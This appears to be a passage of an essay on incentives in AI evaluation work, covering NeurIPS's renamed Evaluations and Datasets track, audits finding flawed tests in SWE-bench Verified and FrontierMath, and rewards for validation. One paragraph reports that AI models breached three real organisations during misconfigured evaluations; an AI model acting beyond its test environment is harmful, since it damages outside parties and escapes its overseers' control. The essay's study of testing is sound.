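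Someone has to invent the procedures used in audits and check that they work. METR says it has contributed to two sets of standards for evaluation methodology, STREAM and AEF-1. If audits become common, companies will have a financial stake in whether such standards are sound, which should create more paid work validating them. But if a law only requires that an audit take place, companies have little reason to pay for a better one, and legal demand would increase testing without adding much research into how to test.

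METR already separates the work to some extent, having recently advertised one job for research staff and another for people to carry out evaluations. The second job can be said to lead to a research career if people in it later design studies, lead teams or move to research jobs elsewhere. It is too early to know whether embedded evaluators will do the same, since the companies made their pledges only weeks ago.

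### Why people move

In the interviews, professionals entering AI safety cited worry about catastrophic risks, a wish to use their experience on something that matters, and a sense of responsibility that had grown with parenthood or with working close to the technology. These reasons concern expected impact, while for some of them pay was a reason not to change careers. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs while supporting families. One had built evaluation tools unpaid, at night and at weekends.

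None of these reasons sound like those of people seeking prestige, but people seldom tell an interviewer that they want to be admired. Most of the group also came from other fields, such as law, government and operations. They were deciding whether to enter AI safety at all, so their reasons may not apply to a machine learning researcher choosing between a benchmark and an interpretability project.

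Standing in the community did affect whether employers noticed applicants. Five people on the hiring side described questions that rewarded familiarity with the community, such as attending its events or programmes, over professional skill. One applicant with ten years' experience in product work was told to build something to show initiative, but nobody could say what would count. For an aspiring evaluator, a benchmark that other people use is an obvious answer. A recruiter who spends 30 seconds on a CV, as one interviewee described, is unlikely to notice a careful check of someone else's benchmark.

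Evaluators may have to choose between freedom to publish and access to models. A job inside a laboratory offers the newest models and the chance to influence their training, as OpenAI emphasises in its evaluation advertisement, but the company controls what its staff may publish. A university offers more freedom to publish and less access. METR and the UK institute fall somewhere in between, and at their current pay many more people can afford to work there than in 2022. A researcher who turns them down for an interpretability job at Anthropic may want the higher salary ceiling, may expect a better chance of publishing or may be more interested in how models work, and it is impossible to tell which from the offer letters alone.

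## 2026: conferences recognise evaluation as science, and audits expose weak tests

Company evaluators may spend years on tests that are never published, so outsiders still learn about the field largely through conferences. For its 2026 meeting, NeurIPS renamed its "Datasets and Benchmarks" track to "Evaluations and Datasets" and widened its scope. That same year, audits found serious errors in some of the tests that AI companies cited most often.

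### What the new name covers

NeurIPS now defines evaluation as the processes, practices, tools and resources used to make "evaluative claims" about AI systems. The definition covers benchmarks, user studies, simulators, audits, metrics and red-teaming methods.

Under the new rules, a paper can consist entirely of a critique of an existing benchmark. NeurIPS also invited negative results and reproductions of earlier evaluations, and told authors that a submission need not "beat a baseline". In 2019, Rendle and colleagues showed that a well-tuned old method matched its successors, but they proposed no new method. A paper like theirs would now clearly fit these rules.

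The track had already invited dataset audits since 2021, and NeurIPS listed them in its 2026 call for papers among the work it had always welcomed. The larger change is that the organisers now explicitly call improving evaluation a goal in itself and have given reviewers criteria to match.

They also require dataset builders to explain what claims their data can support, on what assumptions, and with what limits. Someone submitting the forty hacking exercises from the power-grid example would have to say whether a score was meant to predict attacks on real grids, and why anyone should believe that it does. The 2021 rules required documentation and a working link, but not this argument. Authors can still submit training data, but NeurIPS (2026) told them to show that it improves results on a stated task, since a dataset with mere "potential" falls outside the track.

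### How reviewers should judge a critique

NeurIPS asked authors to label each submission as one of eight types of contribution, five about evaluations and three about datasets. Its reviewing guidelines explain what quality, clarity, significance and originality mean for each type.

For papers that audit or reproduce earlier evaluations, reviewers should look for systematic analysis and, if the result is negative, careful controls. For papers on methodology, they should ask, among other things, whether the proposal would change the conclusions people draw from existing benchmarks. No type of paper needs a new method to count as original, because exposing a failure or testing someone else's method counts equally. If reviewers follow this rule, it will address authors' complaints in 2025 that reviewers cared too much about new methods.

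The criteria may still work against an auditor who finds little wrong. Suppose a researcher spends six months checking a benchmark's 500 answers, finds five mistakes, and shows that correcting them leaves the ranking of models unchanged. This is useful to everyone who uses the benchmark. Reviewers could count it as an insight into the benchmark's robustness, but the guidance on originality for this type refers to failure modes and the limits of established practice. A researcher who found a hundred mistakes would have an easier case to make, so auditors have a reason to pick benchmarks they already suspect.

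Software for running evaluations has its own type too. Reviewers should ask whether a tool is robust and well documented, and in most cases reject the paper if the authors don't release the code. An engineer can therefore get a NeurIPS paper for building evaluation platforms, which outsiders rarely see. But the code-release rule excludes most people who do this work at AI companies, unless their employers are willing to publish the software.

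Two changes bring the track closer to ordinary scientific reviewing. Reviewers no longer see authors' names by default, except when a dataset can't reasonably be anonymised. They also may not use language models, whereas the main track is running an experiment that allows some use. Authors had complained about AI-generated feedback the year before.

NeurIPS was due to announce its decisions on 24 September 2026, but it does not seem to have published submission or acceptance figures for the renamed track. Total submissions would be a poor measure of the new rules' effect, because they had been rising for other reasons. If NeurIPS published the number of papers submitted and accepted under each of the eight labels, people could tell whether audits are rare because reviewers reject them or because hardly anyone writes them. The label "Benchmark Design and Benchmark Analysis" would remain ambiguous,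 since it covers both new benchmarks and studies of what is wrong with old ones.

The 2026 NeurIPS prizes are also still to come, as the conference opens in Sydney on 6 December (NeurIPS, 2026). In 2025, the most recent year for comparison, one of the four best papers came from the benchmark track. NeurIPS says that the main conference's programme chairs and the benchmark track's chairs nominated the award committee, which chose from both tracks. The prize therefore no longer reflects the judgement of dataset specialists alone.

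### Promotion or removal?

When NeurIPS announced the new scope, it said that work that authors had previously sent to the main track could now fit better in this one. Evaluation researchers could take this as good or bad news.

Schaeffer and colleagues won a main-track prize at NeurIPS in 2023 for showing that the choice of metric can make abilities seem to appear suddenly. Main-track reviewers might have faulted an equally careful paper of the same kind, but with a less startling result, for lacking a new method. The Evaluations and Datasets track should review such a paper better, because its reviewers are instructed not to ask for one. The track's papers appear in the same proceedings as the rest, and NeurIPS says it aims to review them just as strictly.

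It would be bad news if NeurIPS were moving evaluation out of its main track. As long as a study of flawed metrics could appear there, nobody could dismiss it as a lesser kind of paper. If all such studies move, people may come to think that the main track is for discoveries and the other track is for checking them.

NeurIPS's examples for authors unsure where to submit give this worry some support. The original ImageNet paper would go to the Evaluations and Datasets track. So would a study that tests language models on legal work, if the test is the main contribution, but it could go to the main track if the findings lead to a new model that reasons better about law. A mathematical proof that several standards of fairness cannot all hold at once would go to the main track, while an experimental study showing that medical AI is less ready than it looks would go to Evaluations and Datasets.

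The NeurIPS organisers seem to be sorting papers by subject, although the result looks a little like the ranking that Schlenker found in mathematics, with abstract work at the top. They would also send *Fairness Through Awareness*, a heavily theoretical paper from 2011, to Evaluations and Datasets, because its main contribution is a new way to define and measure fairness. They add that the examples are not judgements of quality.

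Another, more mundane explanation is that NeurIPS needed a clear boundary between the two tracks, and any boundary would have moved some papers. NeurIPS reported that the track's 2025 chairs had noted that papers on benchmarks and evaluations most often straddled the two.

Authors' choices should eventually show which reading is closer to the truth. If a paper could fit either track, NeurIPS tells its authors to choose based on how they want reviewers to judge the work, and doesn't let them switch later. If well-known groups keep framing their evaluation papers as methods papers to get them into the main track, they probably think a main-track paper is worth more. But the evaluation label can't be doing them much harm if they choose that track even when they have a good case for the main one.

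### Eighty-two broken problems

Validation had become urgent by then. In SWE-bench Verified, one of the most quoted tests of AI programming, a model receives a description of a real software problem and must change the code to fix it. Hidden tests then check whether the change works. OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark in February 2026 and concluded that it no longer measured coding ability well, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

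OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. In most of these cases, the tests required solutions to match details of the original programmer's fix that weren't in the problem description. In others, they checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems (27.6% of the set of 500) that OpenAI chose because models struggled with them. The flawed problems, about 82, make up 16.4% of the full set. The true rate could be higher, because OpenAI had less reason to look at problems that models usually solved, where a test might be too lenient instead of too strict.

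Even 82 problems matter a lot when the best models are only a few points apart. If the tests for all 82 accepted only solutions close to the original fixes, an excellent programmer who had never seen those fixes could score at most about 84%, while a model that had memorised them could score 100%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so beyond a certain point a higher score could reflect memorisation.

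OpenAI had recommended that developers report results on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI. OpenAI also audited that benchmark and found flaws in about 30% of its 731 tasks. Then in June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems and reduced Tier 4, the hardest group, from 50 to 43.

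| Benchmark | Who released it, and when | Who checked it | Time until the audit or correction | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, August 2024 | OpenAI | about 18 months | Flawed tests in at least 59.4% of 138 selected problems |
| SWE-bench Pro | Scale AI, September 2025 | OpenAI | about a year at most | Flaws in about 30% of 731 tasks |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, November 2024 | Epoch AI | about 19 months | Errors in 42% of problems |

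The three percentages can't be used to rank the benchmarks by quality, since one comes from a selected sample and the checkers had different standards for what counted as a flaw.

### Who checks, and why so late

In two of the three cases, the organisation that released the benchmark also found its errors. All three checks came from organisations that had a practical interest in the scores and didn't need a conference to judge the work novel. OpenAI wanted to measure its models accurately, and flawed tests also made them look worse than they were. Epoch's reputation depends on people trusting its numbers.

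The organisations got some public credit for the audits, including press coverage. The benefit to individual employees is less clear. Someone who spent months reading failed attempts at programming problems could mention the audit in a job interview, but a company announcement doesn't add to citation counts as a paper does. OpenAI's audit may well have helped the careers of those who worked on it within the company, where colleagues knew how much work it had taken.

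The errors in SWE-bench Verified don't by themselves show that the low prestige of checking is to blame. The benchmark was already the product of a large validation project. In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three people looking at each one, and kept 500 that seemed sound. The project was well funded, and its organisers gained recognition because their filtered version became the standard, but they still missed at least 82 flawed problems.

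Another possible explanation is timing. When a weak model fails a programming problem, the cause is usually the model's own limitations. Once models solve nearly all the problems, the few they still fail are worth checking. Wei noticed the same pattern with Natural Questions, where GPT-4's disagreements with the official answers were usually due to errors in those answers. An audit done 18 months after a benchmark's release may therefore find more errors per hour of work than one done on the first day.

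FrontierMath was also harder to check because Epoch kept most of its problems secret so that models couldn't train on them. Mathematicians who might have noticed mistakes for free couldn't see the problems, and making auditing more prestigious wouldn't help them do so.

Prestige could still have made the delays longer. One test would be to pay for a full audit of several new benchmarks soon after release, then audit them again when models reach high scores. If the early audits caught most of the errors, the old delays were avoidable, and the question would be why nobody had done the work sooner; otherwise, the checking itself is hard.

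Mistakes in running a test can also do harm outside the laboratory. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. The disclosure makes it hard to regard isolating a test environment as routine work, but there is no good evidence yet that evaluation engineers gained esteem from it. NeurIPS had already recognised evaluation software as a type of contribution, with a paper deadline in early May, so its decision can't have been a response to the disclosure. Companies may give these engineers more money and authority, or they may just blame them when something goes wrong. One sign of higher standing would be that the engineer responsible for the environment can now stop an evaluation that senior researchers want to run.

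### Benchmarks that passed peer review

A benchmark can have a fully correct answer key and still fail to measure what its name suggests. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Twenty-nine experts examined the papers for construct validity, the degree to which a test captures the idea it is supposed to measure.

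Many of the benchmarks were presented as tests of qualities that people define differently, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Some also mixed one ability with another. For instance, if a model solves a logic puzzle but gets no credit because its answer is in the wrong format, its score partly reflects how well it follows formatting instructions. Only about 16% of the benchmarks included statistical tests or uncertainty estimates for comparing models.

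This review is better evidence about incentives than the audits are. Computing a margin of error takes a few lines of code, so difficulty can't explain why five out of six papers didn't use one. All the papers had passed peer review at good conferences, so authors could skip this step and still get published. The review doesn't show whether peer reviewers looked down on such work or never thought to ask for it. It also covers only published papers, so it can't show whether careful benchmarks were more or less likely to be accepted.

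The review appeared in the NeurIPS benchmark track in 2025, before the track was renamed. A study that criticised hundreds of benchmarks and introduced none could therefore be accepted under the old rules, at least when it was this large.

### The reward for an alarming result

Mayne, who co-wrote the review, describes how careful tests help funders and safety researchers direct their effort to the worst threats. Evaluators first show that a threat is possible, then estimate how often it would occur in realistic use and how much harm it would do. If a test exaggerates one threat, the others get less effort.

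Suppose two threats are equally harmful and each would occur in 2% of realistic uses. A funder who knew this would split $10 million equally between them. But suppose a test without proper controls gives a rate of 8% for the first threat, while the measured rate for the second is still 2%. If the funder divides the money in proportion to these rates, the first threat gets $8 million and the second gets $2 million.

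Even if alarming demonstrations bring in more money overall, as their defenders usually argue, some safety problems can end up with less. In this example, which is cruder than real funding decisions, doubling the total to $20 million would still leave the second threat with only $4 million, less than it would have had under an accurate test and the original budget. The total would have to reach $25 million to match that earlier amount. Even so, Mayne says that some researchers who expect powerful AI soon openly favour scary demonstrations.

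He doesn't provide figures on whether alarming results get more attention than careful ones, and the claim is hard to test because alarming results are sometimes correct. One could compare press coverage and citations for pairs of studies of the same behaviour, where only one study had a control condition. The effect would probably also apply to claims about benchmarks. OpenAI's audit is easier to remember as "59.4% of problems" than as "at least 16.4% of the benchmark", though users of the benchmark need the second figure.

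### Do badges work?

Making careful work visible is an inexpensive way to reward it. In 2014 the journal *Psychological Science* began printing a small badge on papers whose authors had made their data public. Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues (2016) tracked the results in *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices*. Under 3% of the journal's papers reported open data before the badges, and 39% did by the first half of 2015, while the rate stayed low at comparable journals without badges. Data from papers with badges was also more likely to be available and usable than data that authors reported as available without earning a badge.

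That is a large change to attribute to an icon. The journal changed several of its other publication rules at about the same time, and researchers who already shared their data may have become keener to publish there. Some of the people who ran the study worked at the Center for Open Science, which promotes the badges. Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett (2020) ran a small randomised trial at the medical journal *BMJ Open*, offering badges to some authors and not others, and found no noticeable effect on data sharing. Privacy often makes medical data harder to share, so badges might still work in fields where the main obstacle is a lack of motivation.

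An editor can check in a minute whether a dataset is online, but checking whether a benchmark is valid takes longer. The word "Verified" in SWE-bench Verified already worked much like a badge. People had in fact checked the problems, but many users took the word to mean that the problems were sound. A badge for validation would need to specify the check, such as "two experts solved every task independently", and include how often the experts disagreed.

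NeurIPS's experience with documentation suggests that how well authors document their datasets depends on the effort required as well as on recognition. NeurIPS reported that in 2025 fewer than 1% of dataset descriptions in the Croissant format lacked the dataset's name, but few submissions used the format's extra fields on data collection and possible biases. Hosting sites fill in the basic fields automatically, while authors have to write the extra ones themselves. For 2026 NeurIPS asked for both, and warned reviewers to look out for empty or placeholder text.

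### A track for reproducing results

NeurIPS 2026 also has a new track for reproductions, run with the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. Joelle Pineau started the challenge in 2018 as a small experiment in which people, many of them students, tried to repeat published results. *MLRC 2026*, NeurIPS's announcement of the track, acknowledges that such studies do badly by the field's usual standard of novelty because they propose no new design and set no records.

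The organisers tried to solve this by adding rewards one at a time. The early reproductions appeared in ReScience, a journal for such work. From 2022 some authors could present theirs at NeurIPS poster sessions, and in 2023 the challenge moved to TMLR, a better-known machine learning journal. In 2025 the challenge had its own conference at Princeton. The organisers don't say how many people took part each year or whether the work improved, so it is unclear whether more credit produced more checking.

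The new track offers less than its name implies. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes it as an experiment, and its papers will not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. Authors must first get their paper into TMLR and then present it in Sydney only, so the extra reward may be worth little to someone without a travel budget. A hiring committee would see a TMLR paper with a useful NeurIPS presentation, rather than a NeurIPS paper.

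The track's organisers explicitly want confirmations of earlier results as well as failures to reproduce them, whereas Evaluations and Datasets is less clear about welcoming confirmations. The researcher who checked 500 answers and found five mistakes might therefore have a better chance of acceptance there, although the publication would count for less on a CV. But submissions should concern papers published at leading venues since 2025, so a check of SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released on its own website in 2024, would probably have to go elsewhere.

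### Credit for keeping a test in repair

Rewarding maintenance has the weakest evidence of these remedies, because hardly anyone has tried it. NeurIPS now accepts papers that redesign a benchmark or refine an existing setup, but this doesn't help someone who corrects small batches of answers over several months, unless the repair is big enough for a paper. *Standing on Shoulders or Feet?* recommended rewarding improvements to existing collections, but its recommendation doesn't show that such rewards work.

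Epoch published its corrected FrontierMath as a numbered version, so readers could tell which scores came from the old problems and which from the new. Each version of a benchmark could also list the people who found and fixed its errors, and papers that used the version could cite them. A conference or funder could try this with half of a group of similar benchmarks and compare how long reported errors stayed uncorrected in each half. If named credit made no difference but a small salary did, the main obstacle was maintainers' lack of time rather than a lack of esteem.
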